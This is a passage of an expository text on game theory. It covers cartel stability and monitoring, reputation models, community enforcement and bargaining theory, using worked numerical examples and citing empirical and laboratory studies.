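The measures all show that the cartel broke down and recovered several times, but they differ on how often it was working and how much collusion raised the grain rate. When Mariuzzo and Walsh re-estimated Porter's equations, the rate was 40 to 45 per cent higher in weeks that the press called stable, other things being equal, and almost twice as high in weeks that the statistical method classified as collusive. The second figure is probably too large, because that method classifies weeks partly by whether the price was unexpectedly high.

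Cheating followed by retaliation would produce much the same switches between high and low prices as the trigger-price theory predicts, so the better test is what set off the price wars. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) found that unexpected changes in demand mattered, but found little sign that suspicious movements in individual railways' market shares did. He took the effect of demand as some support for the theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion using grain prices from the New York and Chicago exchanges, finding that breakdowns tended to follow unexpected changes in the New York price.

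This is good evidence that the railways often fought after bad luck. The model fits less well with the fact that they had figures for each member's traffic, which should have been a better guide to cheating than total demand. It isn't obvious why they didn't rely on these figures more. Entry may also have contributed to the fighting. A new line, the Chicago and Atlantic, joined the trade in mid-1883. Excluding 1881, the cartel's two worst full years by the press measure came after that. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, attribute some of the price cutting to entry as well as to demand.

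The express companies also colluded in this period, and their cartel had no breakdowns. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares them with the railways and points to debt as the difference. The railways had borrowed heavily, while the express companies were all creditors. A firm that owes interest may need revenue now more than it values next year's cooperation, which has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

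### How long cartels last and how members check one another

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cutting was the main obstacle to collusion, and many economists came to expect cartels to collapse quickly. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of empirical studies and found that many cartels survive. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year and some lasted for decades.

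Cheating was a less common cause of cartel failure than Stigler's argument suggests. Cartels had more difficulty with new competitors entering the market and with revising their agreements when conditions changed. Those with an organisation that could handle such revisions were more likely to survive. Researchers mostly study cartels that were discovered or operated openly, so nobody knows how well these findings describe the rest.

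Cartel members can also monitor each other's sales instead of relying on the market price. In at least one modern case, firms hired an international accounting firm to audit the sales figures they reported to one another. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) modeled cartels whose members know how much each of them sold but not at what price, so they can't tell whether high sales came from a secret discount or from luck with customers. In their model, a threat to punish all members equally can't sustain collusion, but it can be sustained if firms that sell more than their quota compensate those that sell less. A firm that secretly undercuts the others then has to hand over part of what it gains. An honest firm sometimes pays too, but over time it receives about as much as it pays, and the firms don't lose profit to a price war.

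### Why larger groups are harder to police

A market price can show that a firm may have cheated without showing which one. In a cartel of two, a firm that hasn't cheated knows that only the other could have, but in a cartel of ten it could be any of the other nine, and the price war hurts all ten.

Each member's action also has less effect on the shared signal. Suppose the false-alarm rate in the earlier example stays at 10 per cent, but one defection raises the chance of a bad signal by 100 percentage points divided by the number of players. The discount factor is still 0.9, and a lone defector still gains 2.

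| Players | Extra chance of a bad signal | Shortest punishment that deters | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 4 rounds | 2.53 |
| 3 | 33 points | 7 rounds | 2.36 |
| 4 | 25 points | 13 rounds | 2.20 |
| 5 | 20 points | none | 1.00 |

With five players, the signal carries so little information about any one of them that no punishment of this kind works, and everyone defects. The exact cut-off depends on the assumed numbers, but adding players makes cooperation harder regardless. Separate signals about each player would solve the attribution problem but create more false alarms. If each honest player has a 5 per cent chance of looking guilty in a given round, at least one of two players will look guilty in about 10 per cent of rounds, and at least one of twenty in about 64 per cent, so a group that abandons cooperation whenever anyone looks guilty won't cooperate for long.

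A larger group therefore needs to punish the suspect without punishing everyone else. The folk theorem that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 for noisy public signals requires signals that let players distinguish, at least statistically, one player's defection from another's. Patient players can then lower the suspect's future payoff and raise the others', much as the sales quotas do, instead of lowering everyone's. This lets them get close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, including those from full cooperation. Enforcement in the trigger-price model lowers profits partly because the signal is noisy and partly because the only available punishment is collective.

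### When each player sees something different

With private signals, the players may not agree on whether a punishment should begin. Suppose Row gets a bad signal about Column. If both have been cooperating, Row should conclude that the signal was probably false and that Column saw nothing wrong. Punishing Column would look to Column like an unprovoked defection and could start a feud. Row would rather let it pass, but if Column can count on that, Column can defect without being punished. A shared signal avoids this difficulty in the trigger-price model, because each firm fights knowing that the others are about to fight too.

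For a long time game theorists didn't know whether cooperation could generally survive private monitoring. In 2022 Takuo Sugaya proved that a folk theorem holds for almost all such games, even without communication, if each player can receive enough different signals and is sufficiently patient. The strategies in his proof are very complicated, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that cooperation is logically possible than as a prediction of what people would do. In practice, players can often make private information public by talking, sharing records or paying an auditor.

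### Leniency and forgiveness in the laboratory

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested what people do when moves can go wrong. They had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only the other player's final move, not the intended one, so they couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection.

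With a benefit of 3, cooperation was not an equilibrium, and participants cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds in their last four games. With the higher benefits, cooperation was an equilibrium, and they cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds. Risk dominance predicted behaviour less well here than it does in games without noise. Tit-for-tat was risk dominant against constant defection at a benefit of 5 but not at 4, yet 79 per cent of participants opened with cooperation at 5 and 75 per cent at 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

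At the highest benefit, the researchers also ran treatments with fewer errors and with none. In the table, leniency is how often players kept cooperating right after a partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often they went back to cooperating after defecting in response to a partner's defection.

| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
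|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they were lenient for this reason. Leniency was sensible because, with an error rate of 1/8, at least one of two cooperating players makes an error in 23 per cent of rounds, so mutual grim trigger breaks down after about four rounds on average. A player who waits for two defections in a row before retaliating is much less likely to retaliate against an accident, because the probability of two successive errors by the same partner is only 1/64.

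The researchers estimated which strategies people used and simulated how well each would do against that mixture. At the highest benefit, the best strategy in use was "tit-for-two-tats", which defects only after two consecutive defections and resumes cooperating as soon as the partner cooperates. Grim trigger earned about 19 per cent less and constant defection about 29 per cent less, although nearly a quarter of participants seemed to be using constant defection. Despite its weakness in theory, ordinary tit-for-tat earned only 2 per cent less against this population.

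Lenient strategies did well in every treatment where cooperation was an equilibrium, but the evidence for forgiveness is weaker. With a benefit of 4, the best strategy in use was to cooperate until two consecutive rounds contained a defection, then defect permanently. Leniency can also be exploited. Tit-for-two-tats isn't an equilibrium, because an opponent who defects every other round is punished only when an error turns an intended cooperation into a defection. At the highest benefit, a player could have done slightly better than anyone did by defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats, but the researchers found no significant use of that strategy.

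Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's catalogue entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, which lists no other replication attempts.

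## Reputation: how past conduct changes what others expect

A player who lets a first defection pass is betting that the partner isn't a habitual defector. The main evidence is the partner's past conduct. People who deal with a player can use past conduct to form a belief about what kind of player they are, and this belief is one meaning of "reputation." The word can also mean a record of past conduct, such as a credit score, that strangers consult to decide how to treat someone.

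Economists sometimes use "reputation" more loosely. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that one can describe two grim-trigger players as maintaining a reputation for cooperating, but that this adds nothing to the analysis. Beliefs about an opponent's type matter only if players are unsure what that type is.

### Pretending to be a tit-for-tat player

In a game with a known last round, backward induction leads rational players to defect in every round, provided their rationality is common knowledge. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about one player's rationality is enough to change this. In the paper's model, Column is certainly rational and thinks there is a probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is rational too.

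Suppose Row and Column play three rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discounting, and q = 0.8. Column will defect in round three whatever happens, so a rational Row has no reason to cooperate in round two. If Row defects in round one, Column learns that Row isn't a tit-for-tat player, both defect from then on, and Row gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If Row cooperates in round one, Column cooperates again in round two, and Row can defect then for a total of 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. A rational Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat for one round. The table shows what Column gets from each of the four plans that end with defection.

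| Column's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a rational Row | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 11 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Defect, cooperate, defect | 10 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 9 | 5 | 8.2 |
| Always defect | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Column cooperates in the first two rounds despite knowing that Row may be pretending.

A much smaller probability will do if the game is longer. Suppose n rounds remain, and measure payoffs as the surplus over mutual defection. A Row that defects gives itself away and gains at most 4. To find what Row gets by continuing to play tit-for-tat, Kreps and colleagues first ask what Column can secure. Column can cooperate until Row next defects, which brings a surplus of 2 per round if Row really is a tit-for-tat player and costs little if not. Tit-for-tat never falls more than 5 points behind its opponent, so Row does almost as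 well as Column. In the running example, this guarantees Row at least 2q(n − 2) − 8, which is more than 4 whenever

n > 2 + 6/q.

With q = 0.1, Row plays tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain, so Column has no reason to defect early either. In a 1,000-round game, both cooperate for at least the first 937 rounds in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. Kreps and colleagues call their bound loose. In one of their examples, it allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although players would defect only in the last one.

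Even if Column knows that Row is rational, Row still plays tit-for-tat when Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row hopes to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because both get higher payoffs that way.

The kind of doubt players have about each other affects whether they can cooperate. If the only doubt is that a player might enjoy mutual cooperation, and so have no wish to exploit a cooperator, cooperation is possible only when both players have this doubt about each other, and even then it isn't guaranteed. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a modeller can support almost any outcome by choosing a suitable kind of irrationality, and their result applies fully here.

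Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of behaviour. The doubt the model requires seems realistic, since roughly 40 per cent of the players in Mao and colleagues' month-long experiment were resilient cooperators, whom a rational player had good reason to imitate. But at q = 0.4 the model's guarantee covers only rounds with more than 18 still to play, so it does not apply to Mao's ten-round games. Reputation probably explains some of the cooperation in finite games, and the slow learning that Embrey and colleagues observed explains some of the rest.

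### A reputation for fighting

The same reasoning can support aggression. In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain with shops in many towns. In each town in turn, a different local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain either fights a price war or accommodates the newcomer. The payoffs below, with the chain's listed first, fit the version in Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024).

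| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Chain fights | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Chain accommodates | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it accommodates the entrant. By backward induction, it accommodates in every earlier town too, and every rival enters. Selten called this a paradox because it is hard to believe. If the chain had fought the first 100 of 1,000 rivals, the next one would hardly expect the chain to accommodate it.

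Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the chain's payoffs. Suppose there are 100 towns and rivals think there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain is committed to always fighting. A rival stays out if a fight is more than 50 per cent likely. In the last town, only a committed chain would fight, so the rival stays out if it thinks the chain is more than 50 per cent likely to be committed.

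In the second-last town, a rational chain sometimes fights to deter the final rival. In equilibrium, it does so just often enough that a fight raises the probability of commitment to 1/2. If that probability was p beforehand, the overall probability of a fight is 2p. The second-last rival stays out when this exceeds 1/2, which happens when p is above 1/4. The threshold for p halves with each earlier town. With seven towns left it is 1/128, which is below 1 per cent, so rivals stay out of the first 94 towns. Because no rival enters these towns, the chain never has to fight in them and its reputation stays at 1 per cent.

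Row's imitation of tit-for-tat benefits both players, while the chain's threat benefits the chain by keeping rivals out. A negotiator can use a reputation for stubbornness in a similar way.

### What a patient player can count on

Both results depend on what the other players suspect. If they saw a small chance that the chain always accommodates, for instance, nothing would change. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a result that holds for a wide range of suspicions when a long-run player meets a series of short-run opponents, who each play once and care only about that round.

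The Stackelberg action is the single action to which the long-run player would most like to commit publicly, given how opponents would respond. The payoff from that commitment is called the Stackelberg payoff. Suppose opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to the long-run player being a type who always takes this action. Then the long-run player's average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is above a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the discount factor approaches 1.

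Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the theorem with a firm that chooses how much effort to make and a new customer each round who chooses between a customised and a standard product:

| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the firm exerts low effort and the customer buys the standard product, giving each a payoff of 1. The firm would prefer to commit to high effort, which would raise its payoff to 2. If the game is repeated and everyone knows that the firm is an ordinary profit-seeker, a patient firm's average payoff in equilibrium can be anywhere from 1 to 2.

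Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm always makes a high effort, and each customer sees what the firm did before. A customer buys the standard product only if high effort seems at most 50 per cent likely. If the firm then makes a high effort anyway, customers' estimate of the chance that it always does so at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. That estimate can double only six times without passing 100 per cent, so a firm that always makes a high effort sells the standard product to at most six customers and gets 2 from each of the others. In the worst case those six come first, which leaves an average of 2δ⁶, or 1.06 at δ = 0.9 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. The firm could always follow this plan, so no equilibrium can give it less.

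Here, patience narrows the range of possible outcomes, whereas in folk theorems it usually widens it. The customers only need to become convinced that the firm will keep making a high effort, not that it is committed.

The bound fails when the firm has no chance to build a reputation. If customers can refuse to buy, and learn nothing about the firm's effort when they refuse, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm earns 0.

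The effect of reputation also weakens when both players are in the game for the long run, as most rivals are. However often Row has taken its Stackelberg action, Column may fear that responding favourably would set off a punishment it has never seen, which wouldn't matter to a short-run opponent. Wolitzky describes an example, due to Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, in which two equally patient players each get 1 if they both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. Each might be committed to that action. But if the probability of commitment is small enough and the players are patient enough, some equilibria give both of them almost nothing. A reputation for cooperating may therefore help long-run rivals without guaranteeing them a good payoff.

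### Why reputations fade

Customers often see the result of a firm's effort but not the effort itself, and a careful kitchen sometimes serves a bad meal. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under such noisy monitoring, a long-run player can't keep a false reputation forever if the behaviour it is known for is not an equilibrium of the stage game. Its short-run opponents will almost surely learn eventually that it is not committed to that behaviour.

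After a long good record, one more bad meal hardly changes what customers believe, so the restaurant can put in less effort tonight with almost no harm to its reputation. The same is true on many other nights, and customers eventually see more bad meals than a restaurant that always tries hard would serve. An ordinary restaurant couldn't avoid this by always trying as hard as a committed one, because customers who expected that would blame every bad meal on luck, and the restaurant would have no reason to try. A reputation can last under perfect monitoring, where customers see the restaurant's effort directly, because one lapse would end it.

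This doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg's bound, which they later extended to noisy monitoring. Their bound applies to the average payoff counted from the start of the game, and early rounds dominate that average. At δ = 0.99, the first 69 rounds carry half of the total weight, and the reputation may disappear long after that. A firm can therefore profit from a reputation during the rounds that matter most to its average payoff and still lose it later.

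Yet old firms do have reputations, so something must renew the doubt that sustains them. One possibility is that types change. A restaurant may get a new chef without telling anyone, so its owner has to keep proving that standards haven't slipped. If the player is patient enough, even a small chance of such a change in each round restores a bound close to the original one.

Reputations can also last because customers have short memories. If customers see only the last few rounds, they never collect enough evidence to work out what type of firm it is. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, the firm builds a clean record, exploits it at once, and then starts again. Mehmet Ekmekci showed that a ratings agency can improve on this. If customers see only the agency's latest rating, an equilibrium exists in which the firm exerts high effort except during rare periods of punishment. If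 they saw the full history, they would eventually learn too much about the firm for this to work.

### Records that strangers can use

In these models, each opponent acts on their beliefs about the long-run player. In a large community, people may also need to punish someone for how they treated others. Michihiro Kandori studied this problem in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), using a model in which players change partners from round to round.

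One of his results shows how cooperation can be sustained without records. Everyone cooperates until a partner defects on them, and then defects against everybody. Defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it, and this prospect can deter them from defecting in the first place. But the number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection needs at least ten rounds to spread through a group of 1,000. This strategy also punishes innocent people, and one accidental defection can end cooperation in the whole community. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, argues that once the model allows for a small amount of uncertainty about the players, enforcement has to target the individuals responsible, which takes much more information and communication.

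Labels can provide that information. Kandori proved a folk theorem for communities in which everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to fixed rules. In the running example, a player who defects without cause could get a bad label. Their next partner then defects while they cooperate, after which their label is good again. This is the same one-round penance that survives renegotiation, except that the player serves it with a stranger, and it still works at a discount factor of 2/3.

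In 1998 the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave a simpler account, which they called indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In their model, the donor gives up c and the recipient gains b. Each player has an image score that goes up when they help and down when they refuse, and players help only those whose score is high enough. This kind of cooperation requires the probability of knowing a partner's score to be greater than c/b. If the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 4, players must know the scores of more than a quarter of their partners.

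A refusal lowers a player's score whatever the reason for it. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because Bob has cheated others. Carol sees only that Ann refused somebody, so she refuses Ann, and then Carol's own score drops. Ann would have done better to help Bob, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes cheats. A good record must therefore distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones. Tit-for-tat between two players also fails to make this distinction.

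The remedy is to judge an action by the recipient's standing at the time. A player loses standing by refusing someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. To judge Ann for refusing Bob, Carol needs to know Bob's standing at the time as well as what Ann did. Bob's standing depends in turn on how he had treated others and what their standing was. A mistake anywhere in that chain can leave someone who did nothing wrong in bad standing.

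Online markets show other weaknesses. A seller with bad ratings can often come back under a new name, so no punishment can leave them worse off than a newcomer. Communities can respond by treating newcomers badly until they have proved themselves, but this also hurts honest newcomers. People may also be afraid to give honest ratings in case the other side retaliates. In eBay data from 2006 and 2007, sellers disproportionately rated buyers soon after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay moved to a system that rates only sellers, which stopped sellers from retaliating.

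Wolitzky also reports laboratory evidence from Kampala that people respond to the chance of being identified. Participants sharing money were as generous to people from other ethnic groups as to members of their own when the recipient couldn't see who had made the offer, but they gave substantially more to members of their own group when the recipient could. This fits a fear of sanctions within the group better than a general preference for their own group.

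### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example, though disputed, is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas who could have kept the proceeds. The economic historian Avner Greif used letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the traders formed a coalition whose members shared news about agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, cite the traders as a prominent case of cooperation without a powerful state to enforce it.

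Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They argued that the traders used courts and other legal means to enforce agreements, and that they worked with outsiders, which doesn't fit a closed coalition. They also found little evidence that the group punished cheats collectively. Greif replied that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with agents in long-distance trade, where he thought the courts played only a marginal role.

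The shortage of recorded boycotts is weaker evidence against Greif's theory than it seems. If news about agents was accurate, the threat of a boycott would have kept them honest, and the traders would rarely have had to carry it out. But news from overseas was slow and often unclear, and under those conditions even a successful coalition has to punish someone from time to time. Greif's theory therefore implies that some boycotts took place, and the two sides disagree about whether the letters describe any clear cases. The traders could also have relied on both the threat of a lawsuit and the threat of lost business.

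## Bargaining over who gains more from cooperation

Patient players can sustain many cooperative arrangements, but they disagree about which is best. Row might most want to exploit Column every second round, while Column would want the roles reversed. Both would prefer either pattern to permanent defection, but they have to settle on an arrangement before they can enforce it. Schelling thought that most conflicts are bargaining situations of this kind, even when nobody is talking. For instance, a state can make an offer by evacuating disputed territory.

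### What each side gets without a deal

The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players receive if bargaining fails. Suppose two firms can earn 100 a year from a joint venture, and that without it the first would earn 10 and the second 30. The venture adds 60 to what they would earn separately. In 1950, Nash proposed a solution that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. In this example each firm gains 30, so the first gets 40 and the second 60. The product of their gains is 900, and it would fall to 800 if the second firm gave 10 of its share to the first.

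Nash derived this rule from four conditions, which Rasmusen (2020) summarises in *Back to Bargaining Basics*. No other outcome may make both players better off. Swapping the players' labels or changing the units in which either player's utility is measured must not change the solution. Finally, removing options that the players would not have chosen must not change their choice.

Because the payoffs measure utility, a player who dislikes risk does worse. For example, two players might have to divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one player's utility is the square root of the money received and the other's equals the money received, the first player gets only a third.

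In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the natural disagreement point is permanent defection, worth 1 to each player. Nash's solution is then steady cooperation, where each player gains 2 and the product of their gains is 4. If Row exploits Column every second round, their gains are about 3 and 0.5, for a product of only 1.5. A player can also gain from having a better alternative without using it. If Column could get 2 without a deal, the solution would give Row 2.75 and Column 3.17, which the players could achieve by letting Column exploit Row in one round out of twelve.

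### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's conditions describe a reasonable outcome but not how the players would reach it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a process in which the players take turns proposing a division. Row makes the first proposal, and Column accepts or rejects it. If Column rejects it, Column makes the next proposal, and so on without limit. As Ray (2006) points out in *Binding Agreements I*, the first acceptance ends the game, so it isn't a repeated game, although it looks like one.

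Let v₁ be Row's share when Row proposes and v₂ be Column's share when Column proposes. Row should offer Column just as much as Column could get by rejecting and waiting a round, and Column should do the same for Row:

1 − v₁ = δ₂v₂ and 1 − v₂ = δ₁v₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

v₁ = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, Row gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. Column can't credibly threaten to reject anything below half, because rejecting 47 per cent would get Column 53 per cent a round later, which is worth only 47 per cent now.

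No other division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose both players have the same discount factor δ, and let M be the most a proposer can get in any equilibrium and m the least. The responder can get at least δm by waiting, so M is at most 1 − δm. The responder also accepts anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Subtracting gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal.

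Patience gives a player bargaining power because they lose less by waiting. If Row's discount factor is 0.9 and Column's is 0.8, Row gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71 per cent, when Row proposes first. Column accepts the remaining 29 per cent because rejecting it would yield 36 per cent a round later, which is worth only 29 per cent to Column now. When Column proposes first, Row still gets 64 per cent. If the time between offers shrank towards zero and each player's patience per year stayed the same, the advantage of going first would disappear and Row would get about 68 per cent whoever proposed first.

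This result depends on how delay hurts the players. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount with each round of bargaining instead of discounting the future. If the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the other player, the first proposer gets everything.

The players in this game also do nothing else while they disagree, whereas Row and Column would keep playing the stage game. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) found that adding such a stage game can restore multiple equilibria. How the players act toward each other while negotiating then becomes part of the bargaining.

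In Rubinstein's game, a proposer can also ask for slightly more without losing anything, until the other side would refuse. Rasmusen instead assumes that every increase in toughness makes a breakdown more likely. In one example, the two players' toughness levels determine their shares, and the chance of breakdown is the sum of the levels divided by 12. Each player chooses a level of 3, so bargaining breaks down half the time, and otherwise they split the surplus equally. The split is equal because a player with a larger share would have more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough.

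### Gaining by being unable to concede

Schelling argued that bargainers try to commit themselves to favourable positions by convincing the other side that they can't retreat. Suppose a union leader publicly promises to resign rather than accept less than 60 per cent of a company's surplus. If the employer believes this, it must choose between keeping 40 per cent and facing a strike. The leader has gained by giving up the option of accepting less, which would have been useful if the employer had refused.

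The employer can do the same. If it has promised its shareholders at least 50 per cent, the two demands add up to 110 per cent and neither side can easily back down. The race to commit resembles the game of chicken, except that if neither side yields, the result is a strike instead of a crash.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) turned this idea into a model of bargaining over time. In each period, both players announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, either player can accept the other's offer, but incurs a penalty that rises with the amount conceded. If both stand firm, they make new demands in the next period.

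Suppose Column demands 60 per cent, and conceding costs half of whatever Column gives up. Column expects a deadlock now to lead to an even split next period, which is worth 40 per cent today. If Row demands 70 per cent, conceding would leave Column with 15 (30 less a cost of 15), so Column prefers to stand firm. If Row demands only 50 per cent, conceding leaves Column with 45 (50 less a cost of 5), so Column concedes. An extreme demand can therefore make an opponent more committed to standing firm, because conceding would leave the opponent with too little.

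Dutta finds equilibria in which the players begin with extreme demands and soften them over time, even though each knows the other's payoffs. "Familiar" bargainers, whose plans must be renegotiation-proof, agree without delay. As the cost of conceding becomes very high, these players reach a single division. This division depends on their patience and the ratio of their concession costs, and the player who finds conceding more costly gets more.

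### Pretending to be stubborn

A player who can't make a real commitment may be able to fake one. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining in which each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. A rational player can imitate this type, much as a rational chain store fights entrants to seem committed to fighting. If offers are frequent, any player who reveals that they're rational gives in almost immediately, so bargaining becomes a war of attrition in which each player waits for the other to concede.

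Suppose two players are dividing 100. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, and a stubborn player would demand 60. Both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. A player who concedes gets 40. Waiting reduces the value of that 40 by 10 per cent, or 4 a year, but the player gains an extra 20 if the opponent concedes first. The player is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding if the opponent concedes at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 a year.

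In equilibrium, both players concede at this rate, at unpredictable times. The dispute has a 67 per cent chance of lasting more than a year. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is that they really are stubborn, and after 23 years only stubborn players remain. A rational player can expect no more than 40, the amount they would get by conceding at the start, although an immediate even split would have given each player 50.

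Demanding more weakens a player's position in this contest. If Row demands 70 while Column still demands 60, Row concedes at a slower rate, so it takes longer to establish that Row is stubborn. To make up the difference, a rational Row must often concede at the start, and the chance of an immediate concession is 68 per cent. If only one player in 10,000 were stubborn, it would rise to 90 per cent. In the full model, where players choose which demand to imitate, delay therefore vanishes as stubborn types become very rare. With enough possible demands, the players end up with the same shares as in Rubinstein's game with rapid offers.

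*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested the model in laboratory experiments that included stubborn types. Participants imitated those types, as the theory predicts.

### How a long future can delay agreement

In the 1980s, many political scientists treated international cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is easier when states expect to interact for longer. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that states first have to bargain over which agreement to enforce. A long future helps them enforce an agreement, but it also makes the terms matter more, which encourages them to hold out for better ones.

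In Fearon's model, two states choose between two treaties. Each prefers a different treaty, but both prefer either one to none. Until one state gives in and accepts the other's treaty, both suffer from having no agreement. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen treaty. Both use grim trigger, and cheating takes time to detect.

Suppose each state gets 1 a year from its preferred treaty, 0 from the other treaty and −5 without one. These numbers match an example of Fearon's. To include enforcement, suppose also that cheating brings a state 20 a year and that detection takes one year. If r is the annual discount rate, the state with the worse treaty will comply when

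20(1 − e⁻ʳ) − 5e⁻ʳ ≤ 0,

which requires r to be at most ln(25/20), or about 22 per cent.

A lower discount rate also makes the better treaty more valuable. At a discount rate of r, getting an extra 1 a year forever is worth 1/r, while a state that holds out gets 5 less each year than it would under the worse treaty. A state is indifferent between holding out and giving in if its rival concedes at a rate of 5r a year. If both states concede at this rate, the average delay is 1/(10r) years.

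| Annual discount rate | Are the treaties enforceable? | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | (no serious bargaining) | – |
| 20% | Yes | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | Yes | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | Yes | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | Yes | 10 years | 10% |

These are the longest average delays in any equilibrium where the states go on to comply. In other equilibria, one state has some chance of giving in immediately. Fearon also analysed a version in which neither state knows how much the other suffers without a treaty. States that suffer less hold out longer to prove it, and the delay again grows as the discount rate falls.

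A longer delay doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss for the states, because patient states mind waiting less. In this example, they lose one eleventh of the discounted gains from agreement at every discount rate low enough for the agreement to be enforceable. The delay is worse for people who bear the costs of the dispute and are less patient than the negotiators. It is also worse if it allows permanent damage.

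### Compromise, renegotiation and exclusion

The model's most restrictive assumption is that there are only two treaties, since states can usually offer a compromise. In Rubinstein's game, players who know each other's preferences agree at once, however patient they are. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can make any offer but have private information. As delay becomes less harmful to the players, agreement becomes immediate in some models, while in others the delay grows without limit. In Abreu and Gul's work, a war of attrition occurs even when players can choose among many demands, which gives Fearon some support. But their work also suggests that long delays occur only when a player seriously doubts that the other side will ever give in.

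States can also lower the stakes by making the terms renegotiable. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, an advantage of 1 a year is worth 100 if it lasts forever but only about 5 if it lasts five years. Renegotiable terms may therefore make a first agreement easier to reach, though states will have to bargain again later. The first agreement still matters if it becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, as in the model in *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2016). Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, add that a government can use its offers before a foreign election to influence that political contest.

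When more than two states are bargaining, the others may go ahead without one that holds out. This risk acts like a higher discount rate, making it less worthwhile to hold out for better terms. During negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that launched Europe's single market, France and Germany repeatedly raised the prospect of a separate arrangement when talks with Britain stalled. Such a threat works only against a state whose participation isn't essential.

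### Evidence from international agreements

Trade negotiators have often behaved as Fearon's theory predicts. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Both had reason to hold out for better terms because they expected an agreement to last.

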